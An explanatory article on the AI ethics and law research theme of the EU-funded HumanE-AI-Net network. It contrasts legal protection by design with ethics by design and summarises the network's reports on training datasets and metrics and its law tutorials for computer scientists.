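# Ethics, law and responsible AI by design in HumanE-AI-Net

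## What was this research theme, and why did the network have it?

HumanE-AI-Net (the HumanE AI Network) was a network of European research centres, universities and companies that ran from 1 September 2020 to 31 August 2024. The EU funded it through Horizon 2020, its research programme at the time, and the German Research Centre for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) coordinated it. The members wanted AI that works alongside people and extends what they can do. Four of their five research themes covered learning and reasoning with a human in the loop, machine perception of people and their surroundings, interaction between people and AI systems, and the effects of many such systems on a society. The fifth, AI ethics, law and responsible AI, was about how developers can build legal and ethical requirements into a system from the start.

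### The network and its method

The EU contributed €11,996,875 of the network's total cost of about €12.1 million, according to CORDIS's *Początek nowej ery współpracy człowieka i sztucznej inteligencji*, a Polish-language summary in the EU's database of the research it funds. The launch notice, idw's *HumanE-AI-Net* (2020), gave 53 partners from 21 countries, including the companies Airbus, SAP, Philips and Thales, while CORDIS's *Making artificial intelligence human-centric* lists 59 participants besides DFKI, some of them bodies affiliated to a partner. DFKI announced the funding as "initially for three years", but the grant ran for four.

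Split evenly between the 53 partners in the launch notice, the network's €12 million comes to about €57,000 a year each, perhaps enough for one junior researcher. The network therefore did much of its research in microprojects, a method that *HumanE AI Concept and Research Plan* (Crowley and Lukowicz, 2019) had proposed before the network began. In a microproject, a small group of researchers from several centres works for a limited time on one specific problem and has to produce a tangible result, such as a paper or a dataset. CORDIS reports that one group built augmented-reality glasses that show surgeons a pancreatic tumour and the tissue around it during the operation, and another worked on a chatbot to help migrants deal with officials. Lawyers and ethicists therefore had many live systems to look at, but little time with each.

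### The plan of 2019

The theme is older than the network. In 2019 a smaller consortium called HumanE AI spent a year preparing a bid for a "flagship", the EU's name for its largest and longest research initiatives. DFKI reported that the European Commission had picked the proposal out of 33 applications and given the group €1 million to write a research agenda. The group later got the four-year network instead of a flagship.

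Ethics and law were part of the bid from the outset because the consortium believed its vision "cannot be achieved by legislation or political directives alone" and needs new solutions to research problems. This statement appears in CORDIS's *Europe’s humane vision for artificial intelligence*, which counts 35 partners from 17 countries. In their research plan, James Crowley and Paul Lukowicz therefore argued that researchers should treat compliance with European ethical and social values as a core research problem, rather than as a limit they respect while working on something else. Crowley, a computer scientist at the French institute INRIA, wrote the plan, and Lukowicz, of DFKI, led the consortium and later the network. Their fourteen contributors included a philosopher of technology, Jeroen van den Hoven of Delft, but no legal scholar.

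Even so, the plan makes a strong legal demand that AI systems be "under the Rule of Law". Under this principle, everyone who holds power, including the state, must obey public rules, and people can turn to an independent court when someone breaks them. Fundamental rights are the basic claims that such an order guarantees to each person. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights (2025) names non-discrimination, a fair trial, education, social security and privacy among the rights that AI can affect. It cites the Dutch child benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, as proof that digital systems can have far-reaching consequences.

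Crowley and Lukowicz draw two consequences from being under the rule of law. The first is that people affected by a system's decisions can contest its research design, its operation and its output. For example, a parent flagged as a likely fraudster would need to learn that a system scored her, and on what grounds, before she could contest the output. Contesting the research design is much harder, because she would have to challenge choices that developers made long before, such as which records to train the system on or what it should predict. Those developers may never have dealt with her or with the tax authority. Crowley and Lukowicz's demand doesn't specify a court or office that would hear her.

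The second is liability, which means that those who put a system on the market must answer for it. Later in the plan, Crowley and Lukowicz justify this by arguing that AI systems are artefacts and so cannot bear moral or legal responsibility. People can hand control to a machine, but a person or a company remains responsible. If the seller could pass responsibility on to the product, nobody might have to answer to the parent in the example.

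### The research challenges

The plan's chapter on the theme starts from a division that Crowley and Lukowicz took from the computer scientist Virginia Dignum. "Ethics in design" concerns how people develop a system, and "ethics by design" concerns how the system behaves. "Ethics for designers" is about making developers aware of their influence on both.

Eight basic problems come next, most of them about values. Researchers need an adequate account of what a moral value is when people and machines interact. They need ways to treat values as non-functional requirements, which in engineering specify how well a system must do its job (how fast or securely, for example), and to break them down into parts that a developer can work with. They also need to measure values and norms, and to understand how values shift as a side effect of people living with AI. Some values will conflict. For example,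 machine learning depends on data that data protection law may restrict, and it is harder to hold anyone responsible for a system that keeps adapting. Handling these conflicts requires transparent methods of setting priorities, with many stakeholders taking part. The last two problems are more philosophical. One is what people must know about a system before they can be responsible for designing or using it, given that it is unclear what "understanding" a deep learning system means. The other is how being humane, being human-centred and respecting human dignity relate to each other.

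The more practical challenges begin with legal protection by design, which means building systems so that fundamental rights and the checks of the rule of law keep their effect. Crowley and Lukowicz list five things it should secure:

- accountability of those who take risks with other people's rights, for instance by processing their data
- transparency about the logic of automated decisions that is good enough for people to deal with such systems safely
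- limits on the purposes of a system, so that people can foresee how it will behave
- impact assessments that weigh the provider's interests against those of the people who bear the consequences, and that those people can contest
- interfaces through which people can use their rights, for example to withdraw from invasive targeting or to detect and challenge discrimination

Part of this work is translating existing law into design requirements. For example, the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, requires that withdrawing consent be as easy as giving it, and a developer can turn that into a specification. The plan called for three results from this challenge: a list of design principles reviewed by both computer scientists and lawyers, a set of case studies, and an assessment of how the principles affect interface design.

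The challenge of ethics by design was to find ways to represent moral values in a machine, verify how the machine reasons with them, and keep meaningful human control over systems that act on their own. Crowley and Lukowicz added the search for hidden discrimination. A system can discriminate without anyone intending it, by amplifying biases in its data or introducing new ones, and only an audit will reveal this. They also wanted tools to discover segregation, which they treated separately because it arises from the interactions of many people rather than from a decision about one person in isolation.

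They argued that predictive tools that cannot explain their results in meaningful terms should not be used for high-stakes decisions in fields such as health, justice and job screening. They saw the problem as deciding which details a decision maker can safely ignore and which information she must have. A tool's accuracy does not settle this, because what matters in the end is the quality of the decision she makes with it.

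The challenge of ethics in design extended to the rest of a system's life. Developers would need methods to analyse ethical, legal and social implications, to involve everyone with a stake from the first research to the dismantling of the system, to prevent misuse, and to check the result through formal verification (mathematical proof that a program meets its specification), auditing and monitoring. Accountability included techniques to correct for bias in data, definitions of fairness that draw on law and the social sciences, and a role in design for the communities that systems have harmed. Because requirements change, checks have to continue for as long as the system runs.

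All this is an agenda for a flagship. One work package in a €12 million network could take up only pieces of it.

### Work Package 5 and its legal task

EU projects divide their work into work packages, and this theme became the fifth in HumanE-AI-Net. Umeå University's *Escaped the war in Ukraine now develops AI methods to stop disinformation* calls the package "AI Ethics and Responsible AI" and names its leader as Virginia Dignum, professor of responsible AI at the Swedish university. Gori's *The Legal Protection Debt of Training Datasets*, a report from the legal side, describes the same package as being about "the legal and ethical bases for responsible AI". The difference in wording is small, but the package did bring together two groups with different starting points.

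Dignum's strand came from computer science and philosophy, and it begins with human values. Dignum's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence* had proposed accountability, responsibility and transparency as design principles for systems sensitive to these values. The approach is close to the "design for values" of van den Hoven, whose work the 2019 plan also draws on. A team using this approach identifies the values at stake and turns them into requirements for the system.

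The other strand came from law and starts from fundamental rights, which people already hold and can enforce. It was based at the Law, Science, Technology and Society research group (LSTS) at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel. The university's research portal lists the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt as responsible for its part in the network over the full four years, on the page for *The disconnect between upstream automation and legal protection*. Gianmarco Gori, a postdoctoral researcher, wrote the group's report on training datasets. Hildebrandt and Arno De Bois, then a doctoral researcher, taught law to computer scientists at the network's 2021 course, according to an LSTS announcement. The Brussels lawyers seem to have joined when the network began, since CORDIS lists a participant in Umeå but none in Brussels for the 2019 project, while the partner list in the University of Bologna's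 *HumanE-AI-Net* includes universities in both cities. The 2019 plan already cites Hildebrandt, however, on the difference between legal and ethical concerns.

After the lawyers joined, one challenge in the plan became a task of its own. According to the network's vision text, which survives in TU Wien's *HumanE AI Network*, the task was to build fundamental rights protection into the architecture of AI systems. A key result was to be a report on "a coherent set of design principles". These principles were to be firmly based on positive law, meaning law in force, from both the EU and the Council of Europe, the separate and larger body behind the European Convention on Human Rights. This result corresponds to the first of the three planned in 2019. The vision text does not mention the case studies or the assessment of interfaces.

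Gori describes how lawyers from LSTS also visited microprojects for what he calls constructive technology assessment, in which lawyers and AI researchers discuss a project while it is under way and look for risks to the people it may later harm. He places this work under a task numbered 5.2, probably the same one. His own report grew out of a microproject on collecting datasets for machine perception, according to LSTS's *Dr Gianmarco Gori publishes on legal protection debt in ML training datasets*.

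### A law in the making

The EU had no general law on AI when Crowley and Lukowicz wrote their plan. They pointed to data protection, non-discrimination and labour law for enforceable rules. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, seven months after the network began. According to *The European Union's AI Act*, a chapter by Smuha and Karen Yeung (2025), the Act was formally adopted in spring 2024. It entered into force that August, in the network's last month. The theme therefore worked with a draft of the Act for about three of the network's four years.

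The Act sorts AI systems by risk. It bans a few practices and sets detailed design and documentation requirements for high-risk systems. Some other systems, such as chatbots, are subject to lighter transparency requirements, and most of the rest to few or none. A party's duties depend mainly on whether it is the system's provider or its deployer. The provider develops the system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. The deployer uses it under its own authority. If a town buys software to assess benefit claims, the software company is the provider and the town is the deployer.

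The EU built the AI Act on its existing product safety law, which covers products such as machinery and toys, and extended that law to fundamental rights. The combination is new, and it relies on methods for managing risks to fundamental rights. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) calls these methods relatively immature compared with those for health and safety. An engineer can test whether a machine guard keeps fingers out, but it is far less clear how to test whether a scoring system leaves someone's right to a fair hearing intact. The legal task was there to work on questions of this kind.

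### Regulation and innovation

The network was wary of regulation. Its vision text on the TU Wien page gives as "a key message" that Europe cannot reach the network's aims "through regulation that hinders innovation". According to the text, European values should instead drive innovation and lead researchers to new and distinctively European products. There was also an economic motive. DFKI, one of the partners, presented the network as a way to strengthen Europe's position in global competition.

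Read strictly, the message rejects only regulation that hinders, which few people would defend, but it assumes that one can tell such regulation from the rest. The position paper *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights, Is It Innovation* (2025) instead treats thoughtful and adaptive regulation as the foundation of innovation. It cites the AI Act's support for small firms and its regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out systems under an authority's supervision, and argues that duties that look like burdens bring legal certainty and consumer trust.

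The network's position is harder to reconcile with its legal task. The same vision text states that the development of AI "is not above the law", and a right that binds developers will sometimes stop them from building what they want. Crowley and Lukowicz accepted this in 2019, when they wanted unexplainable tools kept out of high-stakes decisions however well they predict. They also wrote that the law has to back such rules because less scrupulous competitors can otherwise push ethical developers out of the market.

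## How does building in legal protection differ from building in ethics?

Mireille Hildebrandt, who led the Brussels lawyers in the network, had coined the term "legal protection by design" years earlier. *Legal Protection by Design* defines it as building the protection offered by fundamental rights and the rule of law into the information and communication infrastructure that people live with. The definition reflects a view that modern law developed alongside print, which lets people interpret a rule differently and argue about it until a court decides. Software that scores people or narrows their options may give them no way to argue. Unless someone builds in a way to do so, rights that look intact on paper may stop working.

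In practice this means, for example, making a system testable, because people can hardly contest an output that nobody can check. It can also mean default settings that check training data for bias. The textbook *Law for Computer Scientists and Other Folk* (Hildebrandt, 2020) adds two conditions for calling the protection "legal". Democratic procedures, including the legislature, must determine what the protection covers, and the people subject to it must be able to contest its application in court.

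### Three neighbouring ideas

Hildebrandt distinguishes legal protection by design from techno-regulation, legal by design and ethics by design. Road traffic illustrates the differences simply.

Techno-regulation, the broadest of these terms, covers every regulating effect of a technology, intended or not. A speed bump is one example. Unintended effects can be larger than intended ones. If a company trains an algorithm only to raise advertising revenue, the algorithm may show better-paid jobs mostly to white men, and so influence who applies.

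A car that cannot exceed the speed limit would be legal by design, meaning that its developers deliberately used technology to secure compliance with a legal rule. Developers first choose one unambiguous reading of the rule and then translate it into code. Hildebrandt warns that these two steps often merge in practice, which hides the fact that somebody chose the reading.

Ethics by design brings ethical principles into development as requirements and tasks. A carmaker practises it when it fits a speed warning because it cares about safety. An example of legal protection by design would be a statute that requires every speed camera to store its image and calibration record, so that a driver can dispute the fine before a judge.

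The software alone does not show whether a design is ethical or legal in this sense. Engineers practised privacy by design for years without a legal duty, until the GDPR made data protection by design an obligation in 2018, and a given piece of encryption may be identical before and after that change. For Hildebrandt, the benefit of the obligation is that people's protection no longer depends on the ethical inclinations of whoever builds the system. Companies that pay for protection also no longer compete against others that skip it, a market argument Crowley and Lukowicz made in 2019.

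### Is "legal by design" a contradiction?

Hildebrandt calls "legal by design" an oxymoron for two reasons. First, somebody has to interpret legal norms to apply them, and anyone who disagrees with the interpretation can contest it. Second, law as we know it depends on people being able to disobey it, a view Hildebrandt shares with the legal scholar Roger Brownsword. Hildebrandt classes a rule that cannot be disobeyed as "discipline or administration" rather than law.

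A word like "reasonable" obviously needs interpretation. Hildebrandt imagines a contract under which an employee must drive a truck from A to B within a reasonable time. A program needs a list of acceptable delays before the truck leaves, whereas a court would look at what happened on the road. Hildebrandt finds a similar problem even in numerical rules, such as limits on car emissions. A manufacturer can block delivery of every car that fails a factory test, but the cars that pass may still pollute too much on the motorway. Even so, almost everyone reads many rules, such as a minimum age or a filing deadline, the same way in almost every case. For these rules, the need for interpretation supports a right of appeal in unusual cases, but hardly a ban on automation.

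Software also no longer needs an unambiguous version of a rule. In the lecture slides *Legal by Design*, Hildebrandt (2021) already asked whether computers might learn to simulate ambiguity and irony from the way people use language. She answered that a simulation is not the thing it simulates, and that a better simulation may leave people less skilled. Language models now handle vague wording well enough to weaken any argument based on what computers cannot do. An argument based on who has the authority to decide what the law means holds up better, because a model may offer a sensible reading of "reasonable" but nobody has appointed it as a judge.

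To contest an interpretation, a person must also learn of the decision and have somewhere to take her complaint. Automation need not prevent either. A tax office, for example, can calculate an assessment without human involvement and still hear an appeal. Hildebrandt accepts this, since she classes rules executed as code under public administration, which people must at some point be able to challenge in court. Legal by design prevents people from contesting decisions when its designers leave out appeals, as they may well do if they aim to avoid relying on trusted third parties.

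Hildebrandt's other reason, that law assumes people can disobey, is weaker as a general claim because many legal rules are not commands. If a will needs two witnesses and has one, it is void, but nobody has disobeyed anything. For rules that are commands, though, the ability to disobey is valuable. A driver who speeds to hospital with an injured child breaks the limit, and a court may excuse her afterwards. If her car cannot exceed the limit, she cannot choose to speed and the court cannot decide whether to excuse her. Hildebrandt makes the same point about civil disobedience, which the law leaves room for but code may not.

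The argument does not quite prove a contradiction, since much depends on what counts as law. But it does give good reason to distrust code that fixes one reading of a rule and leaves no chance to object. Hildebrandt's practical conclusion is milder than the word "oxymoron" suggests. With checks and legal remedies in place, such systems may contribute to compliance, though they cannot guarantee it.

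### The case for ethics by design

*Ethics By Design and Ethics of Use Approaches for Artificial Intelligence* (Dainow and Brey, 2021) sets out ethics by design in detail for the European Commission's research department. It starts from six principles: respect for human agency, privacy and data governance, fairness, well-being, transparency, and accountability and oversight. Developers turn each principle into requirements for the system, then turn those requirements into tasks across six phases, from setting objectives to testing. They fit the tasks into whatever development method they already use.

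One requirement under the transparency principle, for example, is that people must know when they are dealing with an AI system. During high-level design, developers therefore check that nobody could mistake any part of the system for a human. Labeling a chatbot as a chatbot is not enough, because some users will not know the word. During testing, developers check whether users understand that they are dealing with an AI system.

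Some of the tasks require a team to abandon a project whose aim is fundamentally incompatible with the principles, and to assume that its data is biased or incomplete until it has shown otherwise. A system that approves personal loans must be able to explain each decision in terms a person can understand, while one that manages appointments needs less explanation. If a system works but fails its ethical requirements, the team has not successfully completed it.

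This method is attractive because it gives engineers work they know how to schedule and check, whereas a statute seldom tells them what to do at a given stage of a project. Ethics also covers harms that the law permits. EU law prohibits discrimination on grounds such as sex, race or age, but a system can sort people unfairly by some other feature, and a designer may then have only ethics as a guide. This is part of what Hildebrandt means by calling ethics "both more and less than law".

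However, the document has little formal standing. It is not official EU guidance, and applicants for research funding do not have to follow it.

### Five limits, and some replies

Thiago Moraes, a legal researcher at Hildebrandt's university, thinks ethics by design cannot protect fundamental rights effectively. Moraes (2026) finds five limits to this approach in *From Ethics to effective Legal Protection*.

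Moraes sees only a weak link between ethical values and rights. Privacy as a value corresponds to a right to privacy, but Moraes sees no clear counterpart for values such as accountability or technical robustness. Dainow and Brey, however, base all six of their principles on the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. In a draft comparison of the Charter with a similar list of principles, Moraes also finds some related right for every entry, including good administration for accountability. The link therefore exists, but it is loose. The problem is that a developer can satisfy a broad principle like fairness while still infringing a specific right.

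Another limit is that ethical theories conflict. A utilitarian, for example, may accept harm to a minority if the total benefit is large enough. Dainow and Brey largely avoid this problem by working from principles that several international bodies have proposed, which people can endorse for different reasons. But people who agree on a principle may still define it differently. Hildebrandt recounts the dispute over COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The journalist Julia Angwin found that it was about equally accurate for black and white defendants but made different mistakes. Among people who did not reoffend within two years, it had wrongly rated 45% of black defendants as higher risk, against 23% of white defendants. The vendor replied that this followed from higher average reoffending among black people. Developers can turn either side's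 idea of fairness into a formula, but they have to choose one. Lawyers also disagree about fairness, but the law has the advantage of a procedure for deciding.

Moraes's third complaint is that nobody enforces ethics. Dainow and Brey do want each organisation to appoint people with "the authority to enforce their decisions", such as a department in a large company or one senior developer in a small one. But these people would still work for the organisation they are supposed to restrain. A customer could write the ethical requirements into a purchase contract, but would then be enforcing them through contract law.

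Moraes concedes that enforceability comes from the rule of law and that legal protection by design does not directly ensure it. The design gives a system features that help the law take effect. Moraes therefore compares an ethical design method on its own with a legal one backed by courts and regulators, but a European company that practises ethics by design is subject to the same courts and regulators. Much of the contrast is between ethics and law rather than between two ways of building a system. The engineering also overlaps heavily, since Dainow and Brey call for logs, human oversight, outside audits and complaint channels too. Legal protection by design remains distinctive because it prepares a system for scrutiny by someone outside the organisation who can overrule it.

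The concession also affects the fourth limit, lack of closure, which means that ethics has no authority to end a dispute. Hildebrandt agrees that it has none, but does not think it should, because a constitutional democracy should not impose a single ethical view on everyone. Her worry is almost the reverse of Moraes's. When a company builds its ethical choices into software, that settles the matter for the people subject to the software, even though the choice may have been made in a boardroom, without democratic control.

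Finally, Moraes argues that ethics by design has no procedure for balancing values that conflict. For example, protecting privacy can make a model less fair or less accurate, and someone has to decide on the trade-off. Dainow and Brey recommend impact assessments and consultation with the people affected, which help reveal conflicts but do not determine who makes the final decision. Courts can apply a proportionality test, under which a limit on a right must serve a legitimate aim and be necessary and proportionate. This gives legal protection an advantage, though judges can disagree about what is proportionate. Moraes also counts impact assessments as legal balancing, but in these the organisation that wants the system usually does the first balancing.

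### A disputed benefit decision

Moraes illustrates the contrast with an imaginary public authority that uses an AI system to help decide who is eligible for social benefits. The example is based on the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority's system treated nationality and dual citizenship as signs of risk. The tax authority wrongly reclaimed money from tens of thousands of families, some of whom also had children taken into care. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

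At the design stage, the two approaches lead to similar work. Under ethics by design, the team would select data with bias in mind, test for discriminatory outcomes and add explanations that caseworkers can follow. Dainow and Brey list national origin among the features to check, so a team that carried out their tasks carefully would probably have questioned the Dutch risk indicators. Under legal protection by design, the team would do much the same because the GDPR and the AI Act require it, and it would have to complete impact assessments before the system goes into use. It would also keep logs and audit trails for use in any later dispute.

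The two approaches differ once the system is running. An authority guided by ethics may train its caseworkers and set up a review board, but it decides for itself how to trade fairness against speed when there is a backlog of applications. Under legal protection by design, human oversight is a legal duty, and outside regulators can investigate regardless of what the authority concluded in its own assessments.

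Suppose the system then classes a mother as ineligible and a caseworker confirms the result. With only ethics by design, she can complain to the authority, which may well correct the error. If it refuses, she can turn to the press or a politician. With legal protection by design, she can demand an explanation, complain to a regulator and go to court. The court can examine the logs and consider whether the system excludes people like her without justification. Its judgment ends the dispute, which the system cannot do by itself.

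The example makes the law look somewhat more effective than it is. The mother could go to court in both cases, and the difference is what evidence she would find there. The Netherlands already had administrative courts, data protection law and a ban on discrimination while the scandal unfolded, and they did not prevent it. That supports Hildebrandt's view that written rights need support from the design of systems. It also suggests that good records will achieve little if courts and regulators are slow to use them.

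### Objections to legal protection by design

Hildebrandt's 2011 paper, subtitled "Objections and Refutations", addressed three objections to her own idea, including that law should be neutral between technologies and so should stay out of design. Hildebrandt (2013) replied that neutral law may need rules for specific technologies. If a new technology erodes a right as a side effect, a rule aimed at that technology can restore it. The reply is convincing about the aim, but specific rules can quickly become outdated or lead to empty routines. Moraes cites cookie banners as an example of legal protection by design, but concedes that many use deceptive layouts to get people to accept more tracking than they realise.

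Another objection was that the approach amounts to command and control, with a legislature dictating to engineers. The later textbook suggests an answer. Hildebrandt wants the public to help assess technologies, and the GDPR's duty of data protection by design leaves the choice of measures open. The measures required depend on cost and the state of the art, and greater risks require more protection. However, a company can use this flexibility to argue that a safeguard would cost too much.

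The last of the three objections was that legal protection by design is techno-regulation under another name. Hildebrandt's answer is that it preserves people's ability to resist and contest what a system does. Some tension remains, because Hildebrandt (2017), in *Saved by Design*, wants developers to translate legal conditions into technical requirements, and translation is exactly what she distrusts in legal by design. The tension is small when the requirement is to keep a log, because a log leaves the outcome of a dispute open. It is greater for a rule such as data minimisation, which allows a system to process only the data it needs. Someone must decide before the system runs which data it needs, and the code then applies that reading of the law. Hildebrandt calls design a precondition rather than a panacea.

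A more practical objection is that the legal approach gave engineers less to work with. Moraes counts 63 tasks in the Commission's ethics guidance, whereas *Legal Protection by Design for ML*, a talk by Hildebrandt (2020) from the year the network began, listed five principles for machine learning: data minimisation, purpose limitation, integrity and confidentiality, transparency, and reliability. She labelled the list "work in progress".

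## What did the theme produce?

The main legal results are two reports by Gianmarco Gori, the postdoctoral researcher in Brussels. The earlier report covers the data developers use to train and test AI systems, and the later one covers the metrics they use to score them. Hildebrandt's group also taught law to computer scientists, and researchers in Umeå worked on information about the war in Ukraine.

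### Why a metric is a legal matter

The network published Gori's *Legal Protection by Design in the AI Value Chain* in 2024. It is 42 pages long, according to Vrije Universiteit Brussel's list of his publications, *Gianmarco Gori*. A value chain is the series of parties who contribute to a system, from those who collect the data to the company or authority that uses the result. The report's subtitle is a question about what role AI metrics should have in that chain. A metric is a number that sums up how well a system performs, and developers usually choose it long before anyone affected by the system hears of it.

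An invented example shows why lawyers should care about this choice. A benefits office receives 10,000 claims, of which 200 are fraudulent. Its system correctly flags 180 of the fraudulent claims (90%) and wrongly flags 490 of the honest ones (5%). The system is right about 9,490 claims, an accuracy of 94.9%, but 490 of the 670 people it flags are innocent.

Only about 27% of the people the system flags have cheated, even though it is 95% accurate. If the office tells a flagged mother the accuracy figure, she, and perhaps a judge, may conclude that she has almost certainly cheated. But that figure counts thousands of honest claims that the system left alone, which are not evidence about her own case. Accuracy is a poor guide even for the office, because a program that never flagged anyone would be 98% accurate and catch no fraud.

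Many such systems give each claim a risk score, and someone chooses the score above which the office investigates. If the office raised this threshold, the system might catch only 70% of the fraud but wrongly flag just 1% of honest claims.

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims caught | 180 | 140 |
| Fraudulent claims missed | 20 | 60 |
| Honest claims flagged | 490 | 98 |
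| Share of flagged claims that are fraudulent | 27% | 59% |
| Accuracy | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The higher threshold flags 392 fewer innocent people but lets 40 more fraudulent claims through. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what happens to the people flagged. If a caseworker only rechecks the file, 490 false alarms may be tolerable, but if the office stops payments before investigating, hundreds of families lose their income because of a program's mistake. Whoever set the threshold has already decided what a court would treat as a question of proportionality.

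Overall accuracy can also hide discrimination. Suppose 1,000 of the honest claimants are foreign nationals and the system, at the lower threshold, wrongly flags 200 of them. The other 290 false alarms are spread among the remaining 8,800 honest claimants. An honest foreign national has a 20% chance of being flagged, compared with about 3% for other honest claimants, while accuracy is still 94.9%. The office won't notice this difference unless it counts errors separately for each group.

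The share of flagged claims that are fraudulent also depends on the test data. If the developer had tested the same system on a sample in which half the claims were fraudulent, that share would have been about 95%. For the office that buys the system, it is 27%, although neither party has miscalculated. The office knows how rare fraud is, but the two can find the problem only if the developer explains how it built the sample. A law that simply requires accuracy, as the AI Act does for high-risk systems, leaves all these choices open.

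### Legal protection debt

Gori's earlier report, on training datasets, deals with this kind of gap between the parties in a chain. COHUBICOL, a research project on law and computing in which Gori also worked, announced the report in spring 2023. The partners in the microproject that produced it released two datasets for human activity recognition, the use of sensors and video to identify what a person is doing. One extended an existing dataset called OPPORTUNITY, and the other recorded beach volleyball serves.

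Gori points out that activity recognition has uses beyond volleyball serves, in healthcare, care services and industry. With more training, a model that learned to judge a serve could help an employer judge how warehouse staff lift boxes. The players are identifiable in the recordings, so the GDPR protects them. But the researchers need them only as examples of how people move, and the model would later mostly affect people who were never in the dataset, such as a warehouse worker it rates as slow.

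Gori sees two reasons why nobody may look after that worker. One is what the political theorist Dennis Thompson called the problem of many hands. When many people each contribute a little to an outcome, it is hard to say who is responsible for it. Machine learning has this problem because different teams collect the data, train the model and build the product, often without knowing each other. The other reason is that developers think less about harm the further they are from the finished product, a finding Gori takes from research by David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus. Some developers compared themselves to a maker of pipe-making equipment whose customer had used it to make gun barrels.

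Gori calls the result legal protection debt. The term adapts "technical debt", a metaphor Ward Cunningham introduced in 1992 for programming shortcuts that save time now but create more work later. In Gori's version, each team that leaves out a safeguard adds to the debt, and the person at the end of the chain bears the consequences. Sometimes a single omission breaks the law, as when a team fails to keep a legally required record. Cases are harder when every step looks lawful on its own. For example, one team might record only young athletes, a second might train a general model of movement on the recordings, and a third might sell the model to employers, whose older staff it then misjudges.

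Gori borrows the term "backpropagation" for his remedy from machine learning, where the errors at a neural network's output determine how the earlier layers change. He argues that the legal requirements at the end of the chain should likewise shape decisions at the beginning. He finds a basis for this in the GDPR, which makes whoever decides why and how to process personal data (the "controller") responsible for the effects. Controllers must judge the risks in context and take account of the available scientific and technical knowledge, which determines both which harms they should have foreseen and which safeguards are good enough. Controllers therefore find it harder to plead ignorance as researchers learn more about how datasets cause harm.

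Much of the practical advice is about documentation. A research team should record, among other things, whose data it holds, for what purpose and on what legal basis, how long it will keep the data, who receives it, and what the team has done about the risks. When it releases a dataset, it should choose a suitable licence and repository, control and trace access, give the dataset a unique identifier, and plan how to withdraw it.

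Researchers have retracted several popular datasets, including Tiny Images and MS-Celeb-1M, but copies often stay in circulation, and other researchers go on using them in good faith. A team cannot warn recipients if it doesn't know who they are, so it has to arrange access and tracing before it releases a dataset.

An annex to the report explains how the GDPR relaxes some rules for scientific research. Researchers may store personal data for longer and, under certain conditions, reuse data collected for another purpose. They are also partly exempt from the duty to inform people and from people's rights to have their data erased or to object to its use. In return, they must first consider whether anonymous data would be enough. If not, they must consider pseudonymised data, which nobody can link to a person without separately stored information. None of the exceptions removes the controller's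 general responsibility. They end when someone uses the data for another purpose, such as a commercial one, which matters because the network wanted its research to reach industry.

The argument's strength is that it relies on law already in force. The GDPR's main duty on controllers also refers to risks to "natural persons", a wider group than the people in the data, which supports Gori's reading that it can protect the warehouse worker too. The argument's weakness is that the GDPR applies only to personal data. If a team makes its recordings truly anonymous, its duties under the GDPR end there, yet a model trained on them can misjudge the worker just as badly. Gori notes that true anonymisation is hard to achieve, which narrows this gap but does not close it.

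Another difficulty is that a general dataset may have uses nobody can foresee, and a researcher on a microproject of a few months has little time to look for them. A duty that depends on context is fair to such a researcher, but leaves her unsure when she has done enough.

Gori also argues that data protection and open science go together. This is convincing for documentation, since the rules for open research data require much of the same information. It is less convincing for access, because a team that lets anyone download a dataset freely has no list of recipients to contact, and keeping such a list makes the dataset somewhat less open.

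### The promised design principles

The network had promised design principles rooted in EU and Council of Europe law, but Gori describes the lawyers' task more modestly, as advising researchers on how to build in legal protection by design. His dataset report does this well for one stage of development, drawing mainly on one EU law. A team could follow its advice on licences or withdrawal directly, which is harder with the five broad principles for machine learning that Hildebrandt listed in 2020. But advice on datasets does not cover other design tasks, such as creating an interface through which people can challenge a decision.

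The 2024 report is the better candidate for the promised result, because it appeared in the network's last year and its title covers the whole value chain. But a study of what metrics can contribute is narrower than a general set of principles, so the network probably did not produce the full set it had planned.

### Teaching law to computer scientists

The teaching began in the network's first months with a tutorial by Hildebrandt on legal protection by design. One set of slides, *Private Law Liability in the IoT* (Hildebrandt, 2020), covered who has to pay when connected devices and software cause harm. Hildebrandt started with a problem her audience knew from that year, strangers breaking into video lessons, and asked whether Zoom was liable or the conference organiser who did not use the security settings.

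By default, people bear their own losses. To get compensation, they must show damage, a wrongful act that the law attributes to another party, and a causal link between the two. The damage from a data leak, for instance, may be hard to quantify. Hildebrandt therefore recommended injunctions, court orders to stop unlawful behaviour. The GDPR lets people go to court when someone processes their data unlawfully, and they need not prove damage to get an injunction.

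Hildebrandt considered injunctions far more effective against security failures than claims for damages, because the company has to change what it does and show the court that it has complied, or pay penalties. This is perhaps the most useful point in the slides for a computer scientist, because it means a court can force a company to redesign a system. But an injunction also requires evidence. She told the class about a Dutch consumer organisation that wanted a court to make Samsung provide updates for longer. The organisation lost because it had not sufficiently shown that Samsung had breached its duty of care.

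Another tutorial, with slides and audio, explained the AI Act as the Commission proposed it in spring 2021. It covered in detail the definition of an AI system, the role of providers, the banned practices, and the requirements for high-risk systems. The description appears online under Hildebrandt's *Tutorial 2020 Legal Protection by Design*, but the proposal dates from 2021, so somebody has probably mixed up two recordings. Students can still learn the Act's basic structure from the tutorial, but it leaves out later amendments to the proposal and so is not a reliable guide to the current duties.

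The largest teaching event was the Advanced Course on AI, a European summer school that the network hosted in Berlin from 11 to 15 October 2021. According to CORDIS, it had 14 tutorials and four keynotes, with 60 students attending in person and 50 online. Network members gave more than half of the lectures. About 250 people attended the open final session, where the computer scientists Ben Shneiderman and Yoshua Bengio spoke.

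Hildebrandt and De Bois taught their law tutorial there on 13 October, according to COHUBICOL. As LSTS had announced, they covered what law does and why it matters to computer science, then the rules on personal data, the proposed AI legislation, and procedure and enforcement. Including enforcement was a good choice, because engineers who know only the content of a rule may not realise who can enforce it against them. The course also led to a book, *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, whose 21 tutorial chapters include a group on ethics and law.

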